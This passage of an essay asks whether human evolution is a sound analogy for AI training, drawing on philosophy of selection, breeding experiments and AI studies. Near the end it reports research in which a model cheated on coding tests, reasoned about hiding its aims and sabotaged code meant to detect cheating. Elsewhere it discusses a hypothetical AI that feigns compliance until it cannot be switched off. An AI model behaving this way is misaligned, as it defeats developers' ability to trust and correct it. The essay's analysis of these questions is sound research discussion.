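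TekhneMakre allows one exception. While a species has room to expand, variants that leave more copies than their rivals often increase the population too, but this ends once the species has filled that room. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, which helps explain why genomes have defences against genes that copy themselves in ways that harm the animal. He added that the details don't matter, because humans score well on any reasonable measure. But humans don't score well on inclusive fitness when we compare what they do with what they could easily do, and inclusive fitness is at least as reasonable a measure as population size.

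TekhneMakre argues that people with almost any aims would have developed technology, because it helps with nearly everything, and that more food and less disease then produced more people. So growth to eight billion is poor evidence that people wanted to increase their numbers. Their choices when they have more freedom are better evidence, and with wealth and contraception they have mostly chosen smaller families. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put world fertility at about 2.3 children per woman, compared with 3.3 in 1990. A stable population needs about 2.1, and more than half of all countries are below that. The UN expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. If the whole world settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and after four generations roughly a quarter of the starting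 number would remain.

One commenter on Cannell's post thought selection would correct this, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Another replied that people have fewer children as soon as they can choose, which is what defection would look like, and that customs change much faster than genes, even in communities that now have large families. Cannell objects to any appeal to the future, since a forecast of human decline cannot be evidence in an argument about whether decline is likely. He has a point about forecasts, but people's intentions are facts about the present, as TekhneMakre says, and many people intend to have one child or none.

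Cannell's optimism about AI depends on judging alignment across a whole population. If many AI systems each care a little about people, their other aims will differ and may roughly cancel out, so the group could be better aligned than most of its members. He accepts that this fails if a single system takes over. To estimate the risk in that case, he imagines one medieval person remaking the world by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he calls the remaining 10% to 50% risk of failure high.

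### Small families among foragers

Sotala's evidence that modern people still act on the desires that selection produced comes mostly from a survey of the subject, *The Anthropology of Childhood*. Besides the Ayoreo, its examples include the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of central Brazil, who allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle because food was scarce in some seasons. Among several foraging peoples, willingness to kill infants was associated with the difficulty of carrying more than one small child from camp to camp. Neglect is also enough to kill a baby, so a desire for sex has never been enough for humans to produce surviving descendants, and people also had to want to look after their children.

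Mothers have many children when relatives help raise them, and when the children can soon herd animals or work in fields and factories to offset the resources spent raising them. Sotala thinks people weigh children against other things as they always have, and cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers again.

This is good evidence that small families are not new, but weaker evidence about fitness, because among foragers a small family may have been the way to leave more descendants. Suppose a nomadic mother has two babies close together. If she keeps both, each has a 40% chance of growing up, so an average of 0.8 children survive. If she keeps only one, it has a 90% chance, so the average is 0.9. In a rich country, nearly every child grows up, so a couple who stop at one child lower their fitness, though they may be weighing the same things as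 the foragers did.

A critic of Sotala's made the related point that the most general human motives, such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death, prescribe no particular action. Old motives can therefore suddenly lead to new behaviour. For nearly all of history nobody could wipe out a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people eradicated smallpox without acquiring any new desire. Sotala answered that this is hardly a change in values, since people in the distant past could easily have admired those who did it. He seems right about that. But a list of such desires cannot serve as selection's goal, because selection favoured them only while they aided reproduction, and we could compile the list only after seeing which ones had.

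| Candidate | Does it work as an as-if goal? | Have humans departed from it? |
|---|---|---|
| An organism's inclusive fitness | Yes, better than the others | Yes, most people pass up easy ways to raise it |
| Copies of a DNA molecule | No, idle copies bring no advantage | Not so far, but a change of medium would end it |
| Spread of inherited traits in any medium | Yes, if only inheritance from parents counts | Yes, for the same reasons as inclusive fitness |
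| Population size | No, a variant can spread while the population shrinks | Not so far |
| Particular traits selected in the past | No, they change with the surroundings | Mostly not |

Both sides are therefore often right. Cannell measures humans by their numbers and Sotala by their inherited desires, and humans have stayed aligned with selection by both measures, but not by inclusive fitness, which Soares uses. Inclusive fitness suits the argument best because it is the only one of the three measures that anyone could have stated in advance and that selection reliably follows.

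### Nobody to betray

During the dialogue, TekhneMakre stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's utility function. Evolution does not plan, and it has no preferences about the distant future. Similarly, a program that searches for faster chip layouts has no preferences about how people use the chips. TekhneMakre proposed two terms to distinguish the cases. An agent is selection-misaligned if a process selected it strongly for one thing and it tries to achieve another. It is values-misaligned if another agent made it and it then undermines its maker's goals. Humans are selection-misaligned with the process that shaped their lineage, but they can't be values-misaligned with it because it isn't an agent.

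An as-if goal can support only a claim of selection-misalignment. It lets us say what a person would do if only inclusive fitness mattered, and how far the person falls short of that. The man who never thought of donating sperm missed out on 15 copies of each gene. But no one was hoping for those copies, and no one is worse off without them.

Soares accepts that evolution cannot want anything, but he does not find this reassuring. If evolution could have told people that it wanted them to stick to their genes, they would have ignored it. He imagines AI systems that take the same attitude to humans and decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as goals. His point about people is persuasive, since they would behave just as they do now whether or not selection had wishes. The AI scenario is a guess, and people, unlike selection, can object while a system is still under their control.

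Evolution's lack of wishes is also a problem for Cannell. He compares the human population reaching eight billion to the best future that humans could hope for from AI. Humans would be there to enjoy that future, but evolution could not be pleased by the size of the population, just as it could not be disappointed when people took up contraception.

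## Can the argument be stated without giving selection a goal?

The argument from human evolution uses inclusive fitness as a standard to measure people against, even though selection was not trying to achieve it. If the argument works, it should still work after the word "goal" is removed from every claim about selection.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* attacks the argument in a short form: evolution optimized humans for fitness, humans did not end up optimizing for it themselves, and so developers who optimize an AI for something should not expect the AI to optimize for it too. The phrase "optimized for" is where a goal can slip in. Without it, the argument becomes:

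1. Among the ancestors of humans, gene variants that left more copies than their rivals became more common.
2. That process produced people with motives, and leaving copies of their genes is seldom one of them.
3. So a process that keeps variants by a criterion can produce something whose motives are aimed elsewhere.
4. Training keeps changes to a network's weights by a criterion, the loss.
5. So a low loss does not by itself show that a model is aiming at a low loss.

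Biologists could check the claim about gene variants by counting copies, and psychologists could check the claim about motives by studying people, without either asking whether selection wanted anything. This existence claim, the weakest of the argument's three versions, can be stated in full without giving selection a goal. One commenter goes further and makes the argument without relying on evolution. On this view, we can know that an optimizer has brought a complicated system to a low loss without knowing how the system achieves it, so we can't confidently predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. Evolution is then only one piece of evidence for the argument.

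A critic may still suspect that "criterion" is just another word for "goal". If a criterion is only whatever the survivors have in common, the rewritten argument has almost no content, because survivors share countless features. If it is more than that, something has to determine which shared feature was the criterion, and selection has no mind that could do so.

### What a sieve selects for

Price (1995) illustrates selection with chemical solutions. Say two flasks each hold 100 grams of salt water, one 10% salt and the other 30%, for an average of 20%. If someone pours out 20 grams from the weak flask and 80 grams from the strong one, the poured water averages 26% salt. The average rises by six points whether the person wanted strong salt water or just found the second flask easier to lift, because the calculation uses only the amounts poured and their concentrations.

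In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to distinguish the result of selection from the reason for it. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a series of discs, with the widest holes in the top disc and the narrowest in the bottom one. When the cylinder is shaken, only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. Balls of each size have their own colour, and the smallest are green, so every ball at the bottom is green. In Sober's terms, there was selection of green balls (the result) but selection for small ones (the reason).

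*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines "selection of" and "selection for" as they apply to living things. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter, on average, than those that lack it, and selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. The sieve has no goal, but the balls it keeps can have traits that play no part in why it keeps them. Anyone who had measured the holes could predict that a small red ball would drop to the bottom and a large green one would stop higher up.

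The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection could draw this distinction. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini discussed hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Every animal whose heart does one does the other, so a process that keeps animals with the first trait also keeps animals with the second. They argued that if selection was for pumping, something must determine what would have happened if the two traits had occurred separately. A Mother Nature who preferred pumping could determine this, and so could laws about which traits win. But Mother Nature is a myth, and they thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends so heavily on the animal's circumstances.

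If they were right, nobody could truthfully say that selection favoured a liking for sweetness because it led people to energy-rich food. The argument from evolution, stated without giving selection a goal, could then not explain why people now eat sucralose.

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) replies that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect. An experimenter could muffle an animal's heart while letting it pump, or stop it pumping while keeping up the noise, and see which change did more harm. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that a drinker can find out the same way whether the whisky or the ice is making him tipsy, so it is hard to see why hearts should be different. The experimenters have minds, but pumping kept animals alive long before experimenters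 existed.

Sober also thinks biology has plenty of the laws Fodor was asking for, though biologists call them models. One of them comes from Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose a generation of 80 males and 20 females mates at random and produces 200 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the average male has 2.5 young and the average female has 10. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who have only daughters will have four times as many grandchildren as parents who have the same number of sons. There is therefore selection for producing daughters, and this doesn't require anyone to prefer them.

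These definitions help with Sotala's complaint that selection favours traits and not fitness. There was selection for thick fur and for a liking for sweetness, because each caused its owners to survive and reproduce better. It would be odd to say there was also selection for fitness, since fitness is the success those traits caused. So Sotala is right about what selection was "for". His opponents are also right that one kind of success determined which traits spread, and the rewritten argument depends only on that.

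However, the green balls are an imperfect model of human motives, because their colour had no effect on where they fell, whereas a liking for sweetness helped people to survive. Wings are a closer parallel. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, imagines a species whose wings evolved because they made flight possible. A new predator then appears that specializes in catching prey in the air. The wings are still adaptations for flying, because that is why they evolved, even though flying now lowers the animals' fitness.

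A trained model might have traits of both kinds. The agent that seeks red things in mazes with red doors is like the winged animal, because seeking red is how it reached the doors. A habit that came along with a useful part of a network but had no effect on the loss would be like the colour of the balls. Such habits would be especially hard to predict, because studying the loss would give no clue to them.

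### A proxy that costs less

A process can keep the same criterion throughout and still favour a motive aimed at something else. Suppose that animals of one species can have either of two motives. The first is aimed directly at leaving copies of their genes. It scores a perfect 1.00 at this, but it needs a more elaborate brain, which lowers its score by 0.02, to 0.98. The second is aimed at a proxy, such as sweet food, and scores 0.99 with no deduction.

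| Motive | Score at first | Extra cost | Net score at first | Net score after conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the criterion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Aimed at a proxy | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If the two motives start out equally common, about 73% of the animals have the proxy after 100 generations, and more than 99% have it after 500. Conditions then change, perhaps so that sweet things no longer contain much energy. The proxy's score falls to 0.50, and nearly every animal now has the wrong motive for its surroundings.

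More generally, if the direct motive costs c and the proxy scores p, the proxy spreads whenever

p > 1 − c

This condition does not include the proxy's later score. The same motive would have spread whether that score was 0.90 or 0.01. The animals in this story have goals, but no step gives a goal to the process that shaped them.

The cost in the example is realistic, as Cannell's point about the 20-watt brain suggests. One reader of Sotala's essay thought that for most of human evolution, people who deliberately maximized fitness would have done worse than others, because they would have made too many mistakes in working out what to do. On this account, complexity produced the proxies, and someone standing in for evolution could not have got a different result just by intending one.

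Yudkowsky gives ice cream as a real counterpart. It appeals to old tastes for sugar and fat, but it did not exist in the ancestral environment, and it lacks the micronutrients that people's ancestors could count on getting. Those micronutrients were so plentiful that, in the terms of the example, a separate desire for them would have had a drawback and almost no benefit until people started making food without them.

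The gap between motive and criterion may not last. After the change, animals with the direct motive leave almost twice as many copies as the rest, so even if only 0.6% of the population still has it, they will be a majority within eight generations. For humans, eight generations is about 200 years, and modern contraception has existed for much less time than that. A model's motives may not be corrected in this way after training ends.

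The gap might also never have opened if 3% of each generation had already been living in the new conditions. The proxy's average score would then have been about 0.975, and the direct motive would have spread instead. Developers can try to do something similar by training a model on more varied cases. But they can include only conditions they have thought of, and some are very hard to stage, such as a model having much more power than its developers. It is also unclear what corresponds to the cost in a neural network. A complicated motive may use more of the network or take longer to learn, but there is no agreed figure to replace 0.02.

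### Which argument would a missing goal undermine?

The commenter who confronted Fowler with AlphaZero also had a more general complaint, that *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* was "analogy-target policing". By this he meant pointing out differences between two things and then calling it dubious to compare them, regardless of what the comparison is for. Any two things that people compare will differ in some way. Evolution helps explain why people have toenails and machine learning doesn't, but that difference alone doesn't make it dubious to compare them.

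On this view, a difference matters only if it undermines the point that somebody was using the comparison to make. The commenter did not think any of Fowler's differences did. For example, no argument about AI would change if evolution had an explicit objective. Defenders of the argument usually cite people's concern for love, friendship and beauty. The commenter thought the drives behind these were stable in early human evolution, so cycles elsewhere in nature, such as those of the lizards, are irrelevant.

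Fowler largely agreed. He accepted that his list of differences could not be used against the "sharp left turn", which he had mentioned. This is Soares's forecast that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalize much further than its alignment. Fowler was mainly criticizing the definition of an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, which he thought needed repair if it did not fit one of the paper's own examples. He also thought Soares would have done better to leave evolution out, because mentioning it started a long dispute that was unnecessary for making the forecast.

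Critics who only list differences between evolution and AI training can fairly be accused of policing the analogy, but that doesn't settle whether some use of the comparison needs selection to have a goal. People who use evolution to notice mechanisms don't need selection to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes analogies as aids to discovery, and picturing selection as a sieve, which has no goal, can aid discovery as well as picturing it as a mind. The sieve suggests looking for traits that training never tested, and the proxy example suggests looking for motives that were merely easier to produce. Researchers can look for both in experiments on trained models.

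The forecast doesn't seem to require selection to have a goal either. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This claim attributes no goal to selection. Much of the dispute is about whether training would produce such an AI.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) adds to the objection that selection shapes genomes and not individual brains. It argues that everything the animals of one generation learn is lost when they die, whereas gradient descent keeps the changes it has already made to a network's weights. This is a serious objection to the forecast, and it would be just as serious if selection had a goal. Another sceptic asks whether natural selection helps to predict anything about gradient descent apart from disaster,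 such as how two common versions of the method, Adam and AdamW, differ. That is also a good question, and its answer doesn't depend on whether selection has a goal.

### One target or several

Sotala argues that human history can establish the strong forecast, that an AI will by default depart catastrophically from its training, only if evolution consistently optimized for a single coherent thing.

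His reason is that humans have a mixture of motives. If a single criterion had directly shaped human minds all along, the mixture might show that minds fail to adopt the criterion they are trained on. But if selection favoured different things at different times, we would expect a mixture, and there was no single criterion that people failed to adopt.

The alternative title of Sotala's essay, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, reflects his view that an AI trained on a constant criterion should stick to it better than humans stuck to fitness. He also suspects a bait-and-switch in the usual argument. Its defenders explain that humans could not have had fitness as their only goal because their ancestors were not intelligent enough for that to work, but then expect AI to go wrong in the same way, even though developers could train an AI towards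 one explicit goal from the beginning.

The critic debating Sotala replied that the weaker version, which Sotala already accepted, was the whole argument and was sufficient. It does not require a strange new drive to appear late in training. An AI might have wanted to make tiny metallic squiggles all along. While people could still switch it off, it would make them happy, because otherwise they would stop it. Once they could no longer switch it off, it would kill them and make squiggles. Its behaviour would change completely without any change in its motive.

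According to the critic, the argument requires only that an AI have some abstract drives, which, like curiosity, prescribe no particular action. Such drives could come from training with one explicit goal, with several, or with a goal that kept changing. The critic suspected that AlphaGo, the Go program that Sotala used as his example of consistent training, has no abstract drive to win, only a collection of drives suited to various situations on the board. Sotala expected the same, but thought that consistent rewards would have shaped all of those drives towards winning.

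Sotala also answered that the passages he was criticising, from Soares and Yudkowsky, do treat fitness as a single thing that humans were optimized for. He doubted that abstract drives lead to anything so alarming. A warrior from an ancient tribe might be disgusted by office life, but modern readers of Homer can still understand what the characters want. The warrior might come to accept modern society if he learned that it offered other ways to earn love and respect. Sotala thinks that if an AI's drives carried over to new circumstances in this way, people would generally be happy with the result.

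The proxy example supports the critic on the main point, because the proxy spread even though the criterion never changed. Changing conditions might have helped the direct motive, since a proxy that fails in some of them becomes less common, as it did when 3% of the animals lived in the new surroundings. So showing that the traits favoured by selection kept changing is not enough to explain away human proxies.

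Sotala is right, though, that how far an AI would depart is a separate matter. The example works equally well if the proxy's later score is 0.90, and human history is little guide to which number would suit an AI. Abstract drives make a large and sudden change in behaviour possible, but that doesn't show it will happen by default. His reassurance from Homer is also weak. Readers understand the characters because they belong to the same species and share most of their drives, which would not be true of an AI with a fondness for squiggles.

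### Misaligned by whose standard?

When the proxy's score fell from 0.99 to 0.50, the animals left fewer copies of their genes. Calling them misaligned adds a standard they fail to meet, and the failure is a problem only if somebody cares about that standard.

Sober's discussion of functions helps show where such standards come from. A knife has the function of cutting because people make and use knives to cut things. If a king intended the same knife to represent his authority, it would have that function too. Nobody intended the heart to pump blood. On one account Sober describes, pumping is its function because, historically, hearts spread by pumping blood. A person who buys a blunt knife can complain that it doesn't do what its maker intended. If a new predator makes wings a liability, the birds are worse off, but the wings haven't failed to do what anyone intended.

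AI systems are more like knives in that their developers want something from them, and have grounds for complaint if a model works towards something else. In the human case, the standard comes only from the description biologists give when they measure people against inclusive fitness.

Human evolution therefore gives no direct support to the last step of the argument, that the outcome may be disastrous for people. A departure from a criterion need not be a departure from what somebody wanted. Suppose that developers want honest answers but train a model on the judgments of raters who slightly prefer flattery. A model that ended up caring about honesty would have departed from its criterion, much as people who use contraception have, but it would give its developers what they wanted, whereas a model that had learned the criterion perfectly would flatter them.

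## What happens when the selector does have a goal?

Animal breeding relies on inherited variation, as natural selection does, but breeders have a goal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks breeding is the better comparison for AI training, because developers can deliberately shape what they train.

He imagines people breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He thinks these humans would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the whole range of things people do today. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the programme carefully, he thinks the programme might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. This conclusion is much more tentative than a forecast of disaster.

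### What a breeder can pin down

A breeder can select against a motive that natural selection had no chance to remove. Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that ice cream appeared too late for natural selection to discourage a liking for it, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want. Developers can also stage the situations that worry them, such as one in which the model seems to be unobserved, much as a breeder could raise some animals in the new conditions of the earlier proxy example.

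A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, answered Christiano with the example of a tiger's coat. It looks bright orange to people, but the animals a tiger hunts are bad at telling orange from green. Selection therefore favored a coat that blends in when seen by deer, while its appearance to humans was free to vary. On this view, AI systems will respond to selection only in the respects that developers know how to test, and may turn out very strange in others. The staff member added that breeders could not produce pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems, even though they started with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, whereas a neural network is much less constrained at the start.

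Tigers are a good example of how a trait can escape selection, but nobody was breeding them. Pugs did have breeders, but their breathing trouble comes from the flat face that the breeders wanted, and anyone nearby can hear it. So pugs are better evidence that people will tolerate a side effect than that they will fail to notice one.

The staff member also argued that a great many internal designs would pass any given set of tests, and that most of them are not what the developers had in mind. A critic replied that counting designs is misleading. The line y = 2x passes through the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), but so does the curve

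y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At x = 4 the line gives 8 and the curve gives 14. Infinitely many other curves also fit the three points, but 8 is still a good guess if the fitting method tends to produce simple functions. The critic cited theory and evidence that SGD has this tendency. A simple function uses fewer weights, or still works when some of them are slightly wrong, so more settings of the weights produce it and training finds it more easily. Developers can also specify the desired output for billions of example inputs, and breeders can't do anything similar. To illustrate the difference, the critic suggested imagining an attempt to breed a dog that speaks perfect English.

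This is a good reply to the counting argument, but the simplest function that fits the data may still be the wrong one. For the agent trained in mazes with red doors, "go to red things" could easily be simpler than "go to doors". The critic accepted this and thought defenders of the argument should explain it instead of stressing how many designs are possible. The staff member thought the preference for simplicity was real but too weak to rely on, and that people who claim to have constrained everything important should have to show it. They disagree about how networks generalize, but both treat the choice of training data as a serious problem.

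### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison with breeding in more detail. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose argument differs from the one about human evolution. Hendrycks points out that AI systems vary, that new ones take features from old ones, and that some succeed better than others. These conditions are enough for natural selection in the minimal sense. He expects competition between companies and between countries to favour selfish, power-seeking systems, as it has among animals.

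Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People usually kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. To predict whether selection will produce selfishness, one therefore has to know who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich use the usual test of domestication, control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Present AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

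They are cautious about how reassuring this is. An army could select AI systems for killing, and those systems would be domesticated but not safe. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would have gone feral, and in that case the authors share Hendrycks's fears. They also compare today's opaque networks to crops and livestock before modern genetics, when breeders didn't know how inheritance worked and new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. They offer this as a precedent for guiding selection without understanding the mechanism, but it also shows that breeders with a clear goal can produce something potentially deadly.

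A system might work out what people are selecting for and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need selfish motives already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This reply works against Hendrycks, who has to explain how selfishness builds up gradually over generations. It does not work against the argument from human evolution, which requires only some motive, such as a fondness for red things, that training failed to distinguish from the intended one.

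In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) calls the genetic effects of domestication "somewhat superficial". Dogs still occasionally bite. Cattle, sheep and pigs are far more docile than their wild ancestors, but they kick and struggle if a slaughterman doesn't kill or stun them at once. It isn't clear how hard anyone has tried to breed this out, since stunning is available.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* also uses dogs as its main example. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a stronger hormonal response to human faces. The post argues that judging dogs by their reproductive fitness in general is a mistake, because breeders selected them for good behaviour in particular surroundings. It likewise objects to judging AI systems by whether they want reward in general.

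The post also raises the problem that a superintelligent dog in its example might replace humanity with owners who played with it more. In ten thousand years of breeding, a dog that loved people and a dog that loved whatever fed and played with it would have done equally well. The post answers that breeders would have time to select for deeper loyalty as the dogs got cleverer, which is Christiano's idea of a continuing programme.

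### Foxes that became tame

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described the method in 1999. Experimenters offered food to each young fox while trying to stroke and handle it, and scored its reaction. They bred from about one male in twenty and one female in five. They also limited the foxes' contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited rather than learned. Foxes in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population by the late 1990s.

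The breeders wanted tame foxes, tested for tameness and got it. They also got more foxes with white patches and curled tails, which they had not selected for. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had altered the animals' hormones and, through them, their development. The experiment became a standard example of selection for one trait bringing others with it.

Lord, Larson and colleagues challenged the example in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). The Siberian foxes descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes there were already tame, and some had white patches. Some of the tameness therefore predated the experiment, and the patches could have become more common by chance in a small population. This makes the foxes much weaker evidence about the side effects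 of selecting for tameness, but the critics did not deny that selection had made the foxes tamer.

For Christiano's purposes, the foxes are encouraging, but the test was narrow. Each generation met the same sort of person in the same sort of cage, so no one learned how a tame fox would behave if it had options that farm foxes never have.

### Hens and quail that shared a cage

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers have traditionally trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried breeding instead. Starting in 1982, he housed each father's daughters together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on how well the hens survived and laid. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a later review, reports that each cage held nine birds.

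| | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Eggs per hen rose by 160%, mainly because the hens lived twice as long. Their daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. Mortality in the sixth generation was about the same as among unselected hens with a cage each (9.1%), so Muir concluded that beak-trimming might no longer be necessary. Since the unselected hens did not share cages, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall in deaths was due to breeding rather than other changes between generations.

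People often add a second half to this story. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Muir also bred from the best layer in every cage, and after six generations he had "a nation of psychopaths" that laid fewer eggs. That doesn't accurately describe the 1996 experiment, which compared group-selected hens with unselected ones. But *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that selecting individual hens from the same base population led to lower production, more feather-pecking and more deaths. The lesson of the popular version therefore seems right, even if its details are doubtful.

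Experiments on quail offer a closer look at why this happens. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises one in which breeders selected two lines for weight at six weeks, with food available only once a day. In one line, they chose birds by the genes for their own growth. In the other, they also counted each bird's inherited effect on its cage mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the line chosen with social effects included had gained about half a gram per hatch. The breeders wanted heavier quail in both lines, but the line chosen only for the birds' own growth genes was no heavier than before, and its deaths had risen by about a third of a bird per hatch.

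Muir and colleagues' estimates for quail in cages of 16 help explain this result. The genes for a bird's own growth had a variance of 24.6, so a typical difference between birds was √24.6, or about 5 grams. The genes for a bird's effect on each cage mate had a variance of only 1.04, so a typical difference was about 1 gram. But every bird has 15 cage mates, so its total effect on them typically varies by about 15 grams. Someone who weighs the birds one at a time credits the 5 grams to the bird whose genes caused them, but credits the 15 grams to its cage mates, because that effect shows up in their weights.

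The two kinds of effect also pulled against each other slightly, with a covariance of −1.2. If a bird's own genes add 5 grams to its weight, its expected effect on each cage mate is

5 × (−1.2/24.6) = −0.24 grams

Over 15 cage mates, this adds up to a loss of 3.7 grams, which cancels nearly three quarters of the gain. The breeder has no record of which bird was responsible.

Muir and colleagues then tested a remedy that kept the same selection formula but changed which birds shared a cage. They estimated each bird's breeding value in the standard way, from its own weight and its relatives' weights, and counted birds that died before weighing as zero. One line lived in family cages, where all 16 birds had the same father, and the other in mixed cages, where all 16 had different fathers. Over 17 rounds, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and 0.13 in the mixed cages, and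 mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. When cage mates are related, a bird with genes for bullying is likely to be bullied too, so the harm lowers its own family's recorded weights.

### Livestock bred for yield

Commercial breeding offers many more cases, though under less controlled conditions. *Undesirable Side Effects of Selection for High Production Efficiency in Farm Animals*, a 1998 review by Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, drew on more than 100 references about chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. The animals grew faster or gave more milk, as breeders intended, but they also seemed to be at greater risk of disease, infertility and other problems. Chickens bred for rapid growth, for instance, had trouble with their legs and hearts.

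The reviewers suggested that an animal has limited resources, so if selection directs more of them to growth or milk, fewer remain for anything else. This helps explain the direction of the side effects. A trait is likely to get worse if the breeder leaves it out of the criterion and the animal could devote fewer resources to it.

Breeders can put such traits back in. Norwegian dairy breeders have selected for health and fertility as well as milk since the 1970s, and American breeders added fertility to their main national index in 2003, after decades of declining fertility. Whether breeders do this depends partly on money. *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare*, a paper about sows, reports that experimenters have successfully selected against undesirable behaviour, but that commercial breeders would not adopt the approach unless it also helped production. The paper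 describes selection that counts a pig's effects on other pigs as more promising, because pigs that bite one another less can also be more profitable.

### Models that learned something else

The equivalent experiments on AI began with small systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dealt skilfully with the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

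The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, which means the criterion matched their intention exactly. The failure came from the training levels, none of which distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of those levels made the failure much less common. Pope has the same remedy in mind for ice cream, but the researchers could apply it only because they had thought of moving the coin.

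These agents were trained only on their game. A language model is trained on text about cheating, loyalty and sabotage before its developers start to reward it, and this affects what it learns from a reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then sometimes included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers also trained a model on examples in which they changed only the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. This model learned to write the same flawed code, but its answers on other subjects did not become malicious.

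Anthropic found something similar with reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took a model that had not yet had safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training runs that they knew were open to cheating. The developers wanted working programs, but the reward depended on the tests, so the model could cheat by, for example, writing a program that ended early with the signal that normally means every test has passed.

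The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to do badly on evaluations unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, although no part of the training had rewarded sabotage.

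The researchers then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training based on conversations. This made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. They had more success when they added a line to the instructions the model saw during training, to tell it that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time and earned the same reward for it, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

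Their explanation is that cheating and other kinds of wrongdoing go together in the text that models first learn from. A model rewarded for forbidden cheating moves towards being a wrongdoer in general, but permitting the cheating breaks this link. The technique, known as inoculation prompting, has no obvious counterpart in breeding, because nobody can explain to a hen why she is being kept. Inoculation prompting also supports the claim in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* that networks can represent what their developers mean in a way that a dog's genome cannot.

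The experiment shows that the same reward for the same behaviour can leave a model with quite different dispositions. Its percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for the models that companies release, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded.

### Wanting, measuring and correcting

| Case | What people wanted | What they selected by | What they got |
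|---|---|---|---|
| Silver foxes | Tame foxes | Reaction to a person's hand | Tame foxes |
| Quail, own growth only | Heavier quail | Genes for a bird's own growth | No gain, more deaths |
| Quail caged with relatives | Heavier quail | Standard breeding value | Ten times the gain of mixed cages |
| Chickens and dairy cows | Cheap meat and milk | Growth and yield | High yield, worse health |
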